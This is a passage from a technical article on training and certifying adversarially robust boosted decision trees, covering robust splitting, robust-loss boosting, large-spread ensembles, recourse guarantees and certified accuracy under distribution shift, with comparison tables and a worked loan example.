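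In **adversarial boosting**, Kantchelian and colleagues attack the current model in every round and add the successful attacks, with their original labels, to the training data for the next tree. In the example, the first tree still splits at 0.40, because the initial model scores every point 0 and no attack can change its prediction. The attack then moves the point at 0.38 to just above 0.40 and the one at 0.42 down to 0.40, and the second tree trains on both moved points as well. Training minimizes the ordinary loss on the enlarged data, so each split requires an ordinary search over more rows, plus the time for the attacks. Kantchelian and colleagues generated more than 11 million attack examples this way. The attack doesn't test a new threshold until the following round, and any flips it misses never enter the training data.

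Chen and colleagues proposed robust splitting in *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2019). It scores each candidate threshold as if the points within ε of it fell on whichever side gives the highest loss, then picks the threshold with the lowest worst-case loss. A threshold of 0.31 puts the point at 0.38 on the wrong side and the other three on the right side. No point is within 0.05 of this threshold, so the loss is 3.57 with or without an attack. Robust splitting therefore chooses 0.31 over 0.40, despite the one training error.

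In practice, the leaf values depend on which points land on each side, so the worst arrangement is harder to find. Chen and colleagues compare four arrangements: none of the nearby points move, all go left, all go right, or all switch sides. This adds a constant amount of work per candidate threshold. GROOT (Vos and Verwer, 2021) finds the worst arrangement exactly, also in constant time, but it builds single trees and random forests instead of boosted models.

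**Robust-loss boosting.** Andriushchenko and Hein also take into account what an attacker can do to the trees already in the model. Their new tree f minimises

Σi L( G(xi) + min over permitted x′ of yi·f(x′) ),

where L is the loss and G is the tree-by-tree bound on the margin of the existing trees. The loss falls as the margin rises, so this sum is never below the true worst-case loss.

With the exponential loss, a training point now has weight exp(−G) instead of exp(−yF). At (0.50, 0.50) in the three-tree model with ε = 0.08, the ordinary weight is 0.30. Using the bound G = −1.0 raises it to 2.72, whereas the true worst-case margin of 0.1 would give 0.90. Training therefore penalizes conflicts between trees that no attacker could exploit, which is probably why the bound is so tight on the finished models.

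For a fixed threshold, the objective is convex in the two leaf values, so an alternating search finds the best pair. The loss can change only at thresholds exactly ε from a training point, so n points give at most 2n candidates per feature. In the example, every threshold between 0.25 and 0.37 gives the same lowest loss, and the method uses the midpoint, 0.31. Each candidate can require a pass over all n points, so the worst-case time grows with n², compared with n log n for XGBoost.

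Deeper trees also need pruning, because a point near a threshold can reach both branches, so a split that looks good within one branch can raise the worst-case loss of the whole tree. Andriushchenko and Hein prune each finished tree until it lowers the bound on the training loss. For stumps, they can also minimise the exact worst-case loss by grouping the stumps by feature. Minimising the exact loss took about four times as long on average as minimising the bound, and neither method produced consistently more robust models.

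### How much robustness each method adds

The table compares boosted trees of depth 4 on six of Andriushchenko and Hein's eight two-class datasets. Each cell gives the ordinary test error and then the exact robust error, in percent.

| Dataset | ε | Ordinary | Attack examples | Robust splitting | Robust loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| breast-cancer | 0.3 | 0.7 / 81.0 | 0.0 / 27.0 | 0.7 / 13.1 | 0.7 / 6.6 |
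| diabetes | 0.05 | 22.7 / 55.2 | 26.6 / 46.8 | 22.1 / 40.3 | 27.3 / 35.7 |
| MNIST 2 vs. 6 | 0.3 | 0.4 / 89.6 | 2.3 / 15.1 | 0.5 / 6.9 | 0.7 / 3.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST shoes | 0.1 | 1.7 / 99.8 | 5.5 / 14.1 | 3.1 / 13.2 | 3.6 / 8.0 |
| Signs: 100 vs. roadworks | 8/255 | 0.9 / 6.0 | 1.0 / 8.4 | 1.5 / 9.7 | 2.6 / 4.7 |
| Signs: 30 vs. 70 | 8/255 | 14.2 / 31.4 | 16.2 / 26.7 | 11.5 / 28.8 | 13.8 / 20.9 |

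Robust-loss boosting had the lowest robust error on all eight datasets. The other two methods left the first traffic-sign model less robust than ordinary boosting did. The attack examples came from only ten iterations of the cube attack, so a stronger attack might have narrowed the gap.

On the diabetes dataset, robust-loss boosting reached a robust error of 35.7%, slightly worse than a model that always predicts "healthy". Such a model has a robust error of about 35% at any ε, because 268 of the 768 patients have the disease.

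The gains can be very large on images. In the 2019 verification experiments of Chen and colleagues, robust splitting raised the average exact radius on MNIST from 0.011 to 0.264, though both averages cover only 50 inputs. The robust model had 78% of its test points certified at ε = 0.2. On HIGGS, the exact radius only tripled, from 0.0028 to 0.0084.

Handwritten digits are an easy case because more than 80% of their pixels are either 0 or 1. A perturbation of at most ε = 0.3 cannot move these pixels across a threshold between 0.3 and 0.7. Andriushchenko and Hein's robust model for MNIST 2 vs. 6 put nearly all its thresholds in that range, while the ordinary model often split close to 0 or 1. The physical measurements in HIGGS vary continuously, so they leave no similar gap for the thresholds.

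A later study, *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (July 2025), was less favourable to robust splitting. It concluded that the boosted version of the method had not improved robustness, but could not explain why. The table gives the study's median robust accuracy over seven runs.

| Dataset | ε | Ordinary boosting | Robust splitting, boosted | Robust loss | Ordinary forest | GROOT forest |
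| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wine | 0.05 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Malware | 0.007 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.58 |
| Ionosphere | 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| German credit | 0.06 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Card fraud | 0.00015 | 0.03 | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.10 | 0.76 |
| Adult | 0.0033 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

These figures don't support such an unqualified conclusion. Robust splitting raised robust accuracy from 0.03 to 0.41 on the fraud data and by 3 or 4 percentage points on three other datasets. It had almost no effect on the malware and ionosphere data, where robust-loss boosting raised it by 15 and 10 points. The study also tuned the ordinary models for robustness as well as accuracy, which makes them harder to beat than untuned ones.

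Robust-loss boosting took 47 minutes to train on the fraud data, compared with about 2 seconds for ordinary boosting and 3 for robust splitting. A GROOT forest trained in 2.5 seconds was nearly as robust as the robust-loss model, so a forest is worth trying first if the application doesn't require boosting.

### Keeping thresholds apart

Calzavara and colleagues change the trees for a different purpose, to make verification fast. Their *large-spread* ensembles, already mentioned with the ℓ1 and ℓ2 certificates, keep thresholds on the same feature in different trees more than 2k apart, where k is the size of the attack. Thresholds within one tree can be any distance apart.

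An attacker can use each feature against only one tree, so the changes that push different trees to their worst leaves involve different features. Under an ℓ∞ constraint, a single input can combine all these changes. The sum of the trees' minima is therefore the ensemble's true minimum, and exact verification takes time proportional to the number of nodes.

The three-tree model meets the condition only for k below 0.05. For k = 0.08, training would have to reject tree 2's threshold of 0.55. Suppose the threshold were 0.62 instead. At (0.50, 0.50) and ε = 0.08, tree 2 can then output only 0.4, and the sum of minima is −0.6 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.1. The tree-by-tree bound now certifies every radius below 0.10, up from 0.05, although r* is still 0.10. However, inputs with x1 between 0.55 and 0.62 and x2 up to 0.40, which cover 2.8% of the unit square, switch to class +1.

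The training algorithm is a small extension of LightGBM. Once a tree has used a threshold, later trees can't split the same feature within 2k of it. If the permitted thresholds run out, training stops. With k = 0.05, at most ten trees can use a feature scaled from 0 to 1, so the rule is much more restrictive for a table with eight columns than for an image.

The table shows results at the largest ℓ∞ attack size for each dataset. The ranges for ordinary models are there because the exact verifier Silva reached its 10-second limit on some points.

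| Dataset | k | Accuracy, both models | Robust accuracy, ordinary | Robust accuracy, large-spread | Silva | Large-spread verifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fashion-MNIST, two classes | 0.015 | 0.97 | 0.47 to 0.89 | 0.88 | 3,448 s | 4 s |
| MNIST 2 vs. 6 | 0.03 | 0.99 | 0.75 to 0.95 | 0.97 | 3 s | 3 s |
| webspam | 0.0008 | 0.99 | 0.61 to 0.97 | 0.96 | 2,142 s | 4 s |

The times are for 500 test points and compare the large-spread model with an ordinary model of the same size. The accuracy columns use the best tuned ordinary model, which may be larger. This difference probably explains why Silva took only 3 seconds on MNIST yet left a fifth of the points undecided for the tuned model.

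These figures prove that the large-spread model is more robust on MNIST, but not on the other two datasets, where its robust accuracy falls inside the range for the ordinary model. Calzavara and colleagues treat any extra robustness as a by-product. They suggest combining their rule with robust training but don't test the combination.

For ℓ1 and ℓ2, where verification remains NP-hard, the verifier fills in a table of budgets with cautious rounding, as Wang and colleagues did for stumps, but with one row per tree. For ℓ0, the table stays small because an attacker can't change more features than the model has, so the algorithm takes polynomial time, even though the paper calls this case NP-hard too. On webspam with an ℓ0 limit, the verifier took 2 seconds for 500 points, compared with 902 seconds for an integer program.

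Accuracy fell more for the other distances. On webspam, it fell from 0.99 to 0.96 for ℓ0 and to 0.96 or 0.97 for ℓ1. The large-spread model for Fashion-MNIST was also less robust than the ordinary one at an ℓ1 budget of 0.15, with 0.66 compared with 0.72.

All three datasets have at least 254 features, so they provide little evidence about data with few features. Two Twitter spam datasets, with 15 and 25 features, are better evidence. On these, accuracy fell by at most 0.02, and the verifier proved limits on the model's score, such as stability around every test point, in 12 seconds or less.

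### Accuracy and the trained radius

Robust training usually lowers accuracy more as ε grows. Andriushchenko and Hein observed this on all their datasets except the shoe images, where accuracy rose slightly at first. With a larger ε, more pairs of points with opposite labels lie within 2ε of each other, and the model must misclassify or be fragile at one or more points in each pair. The 2025 study used much smaller radii on several datasets and found little loss of accuracy. On the fraud data, robust-loss boosting was slightly more accurate than ordinary boosting, at 0.78 compared with 0.76.

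Some of the apparent gain can come from predicting the most common class more often. According to the 2025 study, some of its ordinary boosted models may have done this on the fraud data after they were tuned for robustness. Reporting certified accuracy for each class reveals the problem, because certified accuracy on the rarer class falls towards zero.

Robustness at one radius or under one distance measure need not extend to others. In the four-point example, the threshold of 0.31 protects the point at 0.20 against changes of 0.05 but not 0.11. The model that Kantchelian and colleagues hardened with ℓ0 attacks became less robust under the other three distance measures. For large-spread models, the tree-by-tree bound is guaranteed to be exact only up to the k used in training, and above that it is still valid but may be loose. A developer should therefore certify the finished model at several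 radii, including some above the trained one, and under every distance measure that matters for the application.

### Training for the opposite guarantee

A rejected loan applicant has *recourse* if some change within their reach would lead to approval. A recourse certificate needs only one change that works, whereas a robustness certificate has to cover every permitted change. *CERBO* (Hossain, Fuad and colleagues, preprint, November 2026) trains boosted trees so that a requested share of rejected people have recourse.

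An earlier method, RABIT (2025), used the tree-by-tree bound in training, summing each tree's lowest reachable leaf value. Hossain and colleagues prove that this bound can never certify recourse. The applicant always has the option of changing nothing, so the bound is at most their current score, which is already negative.

Their certifier instead constructs one specific change. It goes through the trees in order and, at each tree's first split, chooses the side with the best guaranteed value among those still within budget. It adds the lowest leaf value still reachable on that side to a running total and restricts later choices to the remaining box. If the final total is positive, moving to the nearest point in the box that is within budget is proven to result in approval.

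An applicant at (0.30, 0.35) is about 40, earns $70,000 and has a score of −0.5. Their age can't change, but their income can rise by up to 0.10 on the scaled axis.

1. Only the left leaf of tree 1 is reachable, so the total is −0.6.
2. Tree 2 also allows only its left leaf, which raises the total to −0.2.
3. Tree 3 allows both leaves. The certifier commits to x2 > 0.40 and adds 0.3, for a total of 0.1.

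An income just above $80,000 is therefore enough for approval.

The method is sound but incomplete, since an early commitment can use up budget needed for a later tree. On a sample of rejected people, an exact program found that 79% had recourse under the models trained with CERBO. A heuristic search found recourse for 77%, and the certifier for 57%. The certifier's main use is in training, where it computes the certified share of rejected rows after every tree. The algorithm then increases the weight on recourse if that share is below the requested level and reduces it if above.

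For deployment, Hossain and colleagues train several candidates, test them on fresh data and choose the most accurate one whose lower confidence limit meets the required recourse rate. At 90% confidence, they could guarantee recourse to 70% of rejected people in 11 of 12 combinations of dataset and budget with CERBO, compared with 2 with RABIT. Where both methods produced a guarantee, the median loss of accuracy was 0.17 percentage points for CERBO and 0.66 for RABIT. These comparisons use the heuristic search, which checks every change it returns against the model. The guaranteed rate applies to the rejected population as a whole and may differ between groups. A change that leads to approval may not make the applicant more likely to repay.

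Robustness and recourse conflict when they concern the same feature. A robustness certificate of radius 0.04 at (0.30, 0.35) proves that raising the stated income by $8,000 will not lead to approval, whether or not the applicant really earns more. A lender that wants both has to decide which features applicants can falsify and which they can really improve, then train for robustness in the first group and recourse in the second.

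## What a certificate says about new data and under distribution shift

A certificate is a proof about one input, so it stays true whatever data the model later receives. Certified accuracy is an average over a sample of inputs, so estimating it for future inputs requires statistical inference. If those inputs come from a different distribution, the estimate also requires an assumption about how much the two distributions differ.

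### From 1,000 test points to the population

Suppose a model classifies 780 of 1,000 test points correctly and a verifier certifies all 780 at ε = 0.2. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of n independent values between 0 and 1 can lie above its expected value. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true share of correct and certified inputs is at least

p − √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)),

where p is the share in the sample. For p = 0.78, n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the square root is 0.039, so the share in the population is at least 74.1% with 95% confidence. An exact binomial calculation gives about 75.7%, because Hoeffding's inequality allows for the largest possible variance.

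Both figures require test points that were drawn independently from the population and not used to choose the model. If a developer certifies ten models on the same points and reports the best, the developer has to divide δ by ten, which lowers the Hoeffding bound to 72.9%. Reporting many radii for one model needs no such correction, because the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality gives the same allowance of 3.9 points for all radii at once.

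The allowance is large on small datasets. Holding out a fifth of the 768 patients in the diabetes data gives a test set of 154, for which the allowance is 9.9 points.

### When the inputs move

The simplest shift changes the inputs but not their labels. Suppose all incomes in the loan example rise by 4%, while the same people repay as before. No income exceeds $200,000, so no scaled income moves by more than 0.04. Every applicant whom the model classified correctly and the verifier certified at 0.04 still gets the right prediction. In general, if every input moves by at most ε and keeps its label, accuracy after the shift is at least the old certified accuracy at ε, which is 74.1% in this example.

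Often we can bound only the average distance ρ that inputs move. By Markov's inequality, at most a share ρ/ε of the inputs can then move further than ε. With ρ = 0.02 and ε = 0.2, this share is at most 10%, so accuracy after the shift is at least 64.1%. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average movement that turns one into the other.

The radius in this bound can be chosen freely. A larger radius reduces the loss from movement, but fewer points can be certified at it. Suppose the same model also has a certified accuracy of 84% at a radius of 0.1 and 73% at a radius of 0.3.

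| Radius | Certified on the test set | After sampling error | Loss for ρ = 0.02 | Accuracy after the shift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 84% | 80.1% | 20 points | at least 60.1% |
| 0.2 | 78% | 74.1% | 10 points | at least 64.1% |
| 0.3 | 73% | 69.1% | 6.7 points | at least 62.5% |

A developer may pick the best row after seeing the results, since the sampling allowance covers all radii together.

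These are bounds on ordinary accuracy, because the shift can take up the whole certified radius. To guarantee robustness against an attacker who adds a change of up to k after the inputs have shifted by up to m, the certificate must cover changes of up to k + m.

### Resilience: robustness at the neighbouring points too

Calzavara and colleagues also pointed out in 2021 that robustness measured on one test set can be a matter of luck, because a proof at x doesn't cover an attack on a neighbouring input that the test set could just as well have contained. They call a model *resilient* at a test point if it classifies the point correctly and no permitted attack changes the prediction there or at any point in a surrounding neighbourhood.

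Suppose an attacker can change each feature of the three-tree model by 0.08, and the neighbourhood extends 0.03 in each direction. The model is robust at (0.50, 0.50) because r* there is 0.10. But the neighbour (0.47, 0.47) is 0.07 from (0.45, 0.40), where the class changes, so the model is not resilient at (0.50, 0.50).

Calzavara and colleagues verify resilience using the same stable part of the input space as in their method for abstaining. They find it without test data by following pairs of boxes through each tree. One box holds inputs before an attack and the other holds the same inputs after it, together with the attacker's cost so far. When a pair connects leaves with different classes, it marks a possibly unstable region. For an ensemble, the program collects these regions from all trees, drops those where the ensemble's vote can't change, and splits the undecided ones. When it stops,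 it treats any region still undecided as unstable, which keeps the method sound. A test point is resilient if the model is robust there and its whole neighbourhood lies in the stable part.

Ordinary verifiers can prove resilience against common attackers, although the paper holds that they can't readily do so because a neighbourhood contains infinitely many points. If the attacker can change every feature by up to k, a series of small permitted changes connects any two neighbours, so stability at every neighbour means the whole neighbourhood is in one class. Resilience is then the same as robustness at radius k + m. If the attacker can change only one feature, as in the paper's main experiments, a verifier can check one box per feature, with half-width k + m for that feature and m for the rest. The advantage of the data-independent analysis is that one run works for every test set.

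In the first experiment, Calzavara and colleagues built 100 test sets by replacing each test point with a random neighbour, and kept those on which accuracy stayed roughly the same. For an ordinary forest of seven trees on breast-cancer data, accuracy ranged from 0.941 to 0.956, but robustness from 0.904 to 0.956.

The next table shows some of their resilience results. In the last column, the lower figure is what the analysis proved. The upper figure counts every test point as resilient unless an exact verifier found a successful attack at one of its sampled neighbours, so the true value lies between the two.

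| Dataset | Model | Training | Accuracy | Robustness | Resilience |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| diabetes | 7 trees | ordinary | 0.714 | 0.649 | 0.623 to 0.636 |
| diabetes | 7 trees | robust | 0.727 | 0.714 | 0.662 to 0.675 |
| cod-rna | 1 tree, depth 5 | ordinary | 0.874 | 0.433 | 0.330 to 0.334 |
| cod-rna | 1 tree, depth 5 | robust | 0.810 | 0.703 | 0.641 to 0.643 |
| breast-cancer | 1 tree, depth 5 | ordinary | 0.956 | 0.911 | 0.874 |
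| breast-cancer | 1 tree, depth 5 | robust | 0.956 | 0.941 | 0.793 |

On the breast-cancer dataset, the robustly trained tree scores better on robustness but worse on resilience. The test used attacks of size 0.15, and training probably placed the thresholds only slightly farther than that from the points, so moving the points by another 0.05 brings many of them back within 0.15 of a threshold.

Resilience covers only test sets in which every point stays close to an original one. A fresh sample contains different people, so the confidence bound is still needed. For diabetes, the sampling allowance of 9.9 points is larger than every gap between robustness and resilience in the paper. The experiments cover only single trees and small voting forests. The analysis took seconds for 9 trees and around 16 minutes for 17, so large boosted models would need the simpler check at a larger radius.

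### When part of the population is replaced

A lender that opens a branch in another city gets new kinds of applicants, and small changes to the features of existing applicants can't reproduce them. *Total variation*, written τ, measures this kind of shift as the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. "Correct and certified at 0.2" is one such event, so its probability falls by at most τ. If 5% of applicants are new, τ is at most 0.05, and certified accuracy is still at least 69.1%, with the same protection against attacks. If the features of this changed population also move by 0.02 on average, ordinary accuracy is at least 59.1% after subtracting both losses.

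Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, replace total variation with the Hellinger distance h. For two discrete distributions, h² is 1 minus the sum of √(pq) over all outcomes, where p and q are the outcome's two probabilities. The distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that share no outcome. If the error was e before the shift, the error afterwards is at most

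e + 2h(1 − h²)√(2 − h²) × √(e(1 − e)) + h²(2 − h²)(1 − 2e),

as long as h² ≤ 1 − √e. The proof treats the model as a black box and needs only a loss with a known upper limit. It therefore holds for boosted trees, although Weber and colleagues tested it on image and language models. Earlier certificates of this kind, mostly based on the Wasserstein distance, assumed a smooth or Lipschitz model, which rules out hard splits. The movement bound above avoids that assumption because the tree verifier has already dealt with the jumps.

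The loss can also be "not both correct and certified", which makes e = 25.9% in the running example. For h = 0.1, the formula gives a certified accuracy of at least 60.9%. Total variation can be at most 0.141 at this distance, and subtracting that gives 60.0%, so the more elaborate bound gains little. It gains much more when errors are rare. For e = 2%, it limits the error after the shift to 7.8%, compared with 16.1% from subtraction. (As printed, the paper's finite-sample formula makes no allowance for sampling error at h = 0. Putting the upper confidence limit for e into the formula above avoids the problem.)

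Knowing what kind of shift to expect helps more than a better formula. If two equally common classes shift to 64% and 36% while the inputs within each class stay the same, h is about 0.1. Suppose certified accuracy on the test set was 85% for one class and 71% for the other, an average of 78%. If the weaker class grows to 64% of inputs, the average falls to 76%. The general bound is far lower because it also covers every other shift of the same size. Weber and colleagues saw such a gap when they drew 100,000 random class mixes for image and review data, with all the errors well within the certified limits.

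Neither total variation nor the Hellinger distance reflects how far inputs move. If all incomes are whole thousands and each rises by one dollar, no new income matches an old one, so τ and h both equal 1, even though the average movement is only 0.000005 on the scaled axis.

### When the same input should get a different answer

In a recession, applicants may stop repaying even though their ages and incomes are the same as before. Every certificate remains true, but the predictions for these applicants are wrong, and a larger certified radius doesn't help. One can still correct the accuracy guarantee by subtracting the share of people whose labels have changed, but that share can't be calculated from the inputs alone.

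Lassance and De Bock (2026), in *Robustness Quantification for Discriminative Models*, address such changes with a different measure: how far the joint distribution of inputs and labels could depart from the learned one before another class became the most likely at x. Under the distance they use, this equals 1 − p2/p1, where p1 and p2 are the model's highest and second-highest class probabilities at x.

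For a two-class boosted model whose score F is the log-odds, this equals 1 − exp(−|F|). At (0.50, 0.50), where the score is 1.2, it is 0.70. The odds are 3.3 to 1, so class +1 remains more likely after any change that divides them by less than 3.3. At (0.30, 0.90), it is only 0.095, although r* is five times as large there. A prediction can therefore be robust to changes in the input but not to a small change in the relation between inputs and classes. Lassance and De Bock warn that overconfident models look too robust on this measure and recommend calibrating the probabilities first.

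### Where the size of the shift could come from

Every bound so far takes the size of the shift as given. The easiest size to measure is movement when somebody can record the same items twice. If a hospital tests 300 blood samples on its old and new instruments and none moves by more than 0.2, at most 1% of samples move further, with 95% confidence. That costs 1 point instead of the 10 from Markov's inequality. (The combined statement then has 90% confidence, since it relies on two samples.)

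Without pairs, an assumed shift is easier to refute from data than to confirm. If a classifier trained to tell old rows from new ones is right on 60% of a balanced held-out set, then τ is at least 2 × 0.60 − 1 = 0.20, apart from sampling error, so an assumed τ of 0.05 is too low. But accuracy of 50% would not prove that τ is zero, because a better classifier might find a difference. Weber and colleagues describe estimating the Hellinger distance from data as largely an open problem. Matching two samples to estimate the average movement also works poorly with many features, because even two samples from the same distribution then lie far apart.

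*A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics* (2022) offers separate tests for changes in the inputs, in the labels and in the relation between them. Testing the relation requires labels from the new population. With enough of these labels, one can measure certified accuracy on the new data directly, without assumptions about the shift.

### How boosted trees fare on real shifts

*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) introduces the main collection of tabular shifts, which contains 15 binary classification tasks. On every task, the best tuned XGBoost or LightGBM model was less accurate on the shifted data. The median loss was 5.1 percentage points, with a range from 1.25 for predicting income in another region to 34.5 for predicting pupils' answers in other schools. The collection includes only tasks on which strong models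 showed a significant accuracy gap, so we can't use these figures to estimate how often a shift reduces accuracy.

None of the other methods, including several designed for robustness to shift, consistently beat boosted trees. The robust methods had a smaller gap between performance on the original and shifted data, mainly because they did worse on the original data. Gaps were larger where class proportions had changed more (correlation 0.71).

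Also in 2023, Liu, Wang and colleagues split such losses into a part due to different inputs and a part due to a different relation between inputs and labels (*On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*). The table shows the results for XGBoost. The last column gives R², which measures how well accuracy on the original data predicts accuracy on the new data across 22 algorithms with many settings each.

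| Task and shift | Accuracy lost | Due to a changed relation | R² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 points | 89% | 0.19 |
| Mobility, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Taxi trips, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Public insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Traffic accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
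| Income, younger to older people (simulated) | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

In 87.2% of the 169 pairs of places or periods with a loss above 8 points, a changed relation between features and label accounted for more than half of the loss. (The paper's introduction gives 80% for nearly the same claim.) Liu and colleagues suspect that the relation changed because of missing features, such as local economic conditions. Input certificates offer no protection against this kind of loss. They may not cover the rest either, since replacing younger people with older ones is a large change in the inputs.

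The two benchmarks seem to disagree. Gardner and colleagues found that accuracy before a shift predicts accuracy after it, with a correlation of 0.81, and saw no clear link between the gaps and changes in the relation. But their correlation pools 15 tasks, and an easy task tends to stay easy after a shift. Liu and colleagues compare models within a single shift, which is closer to what a developer choosing a model has to do.

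Newer studies add little about boosted trees. *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (2025) tested nine datasets from the two benchmarks and found XGBoost the best model overall, though its lead over the pretrained TabPFN v2 was smaller when mainly the inputs changed. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues, 2026) tested nine pretrained models, including later versions of TabPFN, on three TableShift datasets, but didn't rerun boosted trees. The area under the ROC curve typically fell by 0.003 to 0.060. These drops can't be compared with the accuracy losses above, because the area under the curve, unlike accuracy, doesn't depend on how common each class is. A later version of Liu and colleagues' *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* reports that robust algorithms do no better than ordinary ones,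 and that the choice of model class and its settings matters more than the assumed set of shifts.

None of these benchmarks tests whether adversarial robustness predicts robustness to natural shift. The 19 methods in TableShift include no adversarially trained trees, and the robust methods it does include guard against worst-case mixtures of the data, not small changes to each input. Training trees for adversarial robustness could help when instruments drift or people round their answers differently, since inputs then move slightly and keep their labels. It could also hurt, because it often lowers ordinary accuracy, and that loss may carry over to the new data. A fair test would take ordinary and robust boosted trees with equal accuracy on the original data and compare them on shifted data. As *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) notes, few studies test established tabular algorithms under controlled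 shifts of any kind.

### Certifying each input as it arrives

An operator can run the verifier on each new input instead of predicting how many future inputs will be certifiable. The system then acts on certified predictions and sends the others to a person. Each certificate requires no assumption about sampling or distribution shift, because it is computed for that specific input.

The certificate also covers changes that happened before the input arrived. If the recorded values lie within ε of the true ones, the true values lie within ε of the recorded ones, so both get the same prediction. If the changes can go in only one direction, the box around the recorded values must extend in the opposite direction. Suppose applicants may overstate their scaled income by up to 0.05, and one reports (0.30, 0.42). The score is 0.1, and raising the income further doesn't change it. But the true income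 may be as low as 0.37, and below 0.40 the score is −0.5. The verifier must therefore check incomes from 0.37 to 0.42, and it cannot certify the approval.

The accuracy of certified predictions has to be estimated from labelled data. Suppose the verifier certified 820 of the 1,000 test predictions, and 780 of those were correct. Certified predictions were then 95.1% accurate on the test set, but a recession could lower their accuracy on new data without invalidating any certificate.

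The share of inputs that the verifier certifies is still worth monitoring, because measuring it requires no labels. If the share falls from 82% on the test set to 70% in deployment, then, ignoring sampling error, the inputs have changed and τ is at least 0.12. A steady share is weaker evidence that nothing has changed, because the relation between inputs and labels can change without affecting it.

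### Wording the claim

A claim about a certified model should name the model, the data, the permitted changes and the assumptions behind every number. For the running example, it could read as follows.

> Version 3 of the model correctly classified 780 of 1,000 applications drawn at random from those received in 2025. A sound verifier proved that changing each min-max scaled feature by up to 0.2 alters none of these 780 predictions. With 95% confidence, the model classifies at least 74.1% of all applications received in 2025 correctly and keeps those predictions under any such change. If the features of later applications shift by 0.02 on average (measured by the largest change per application) and repayment outcomes stay the same, the model will classify at least 64.1% of them correctly. The 64.1% figure relies on this assumed shift and does not allow for further manipulation. Neither percentage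 accounts for a change in how age and income relate to repayment, which the bank will check for every quarter using newly observed repayments.
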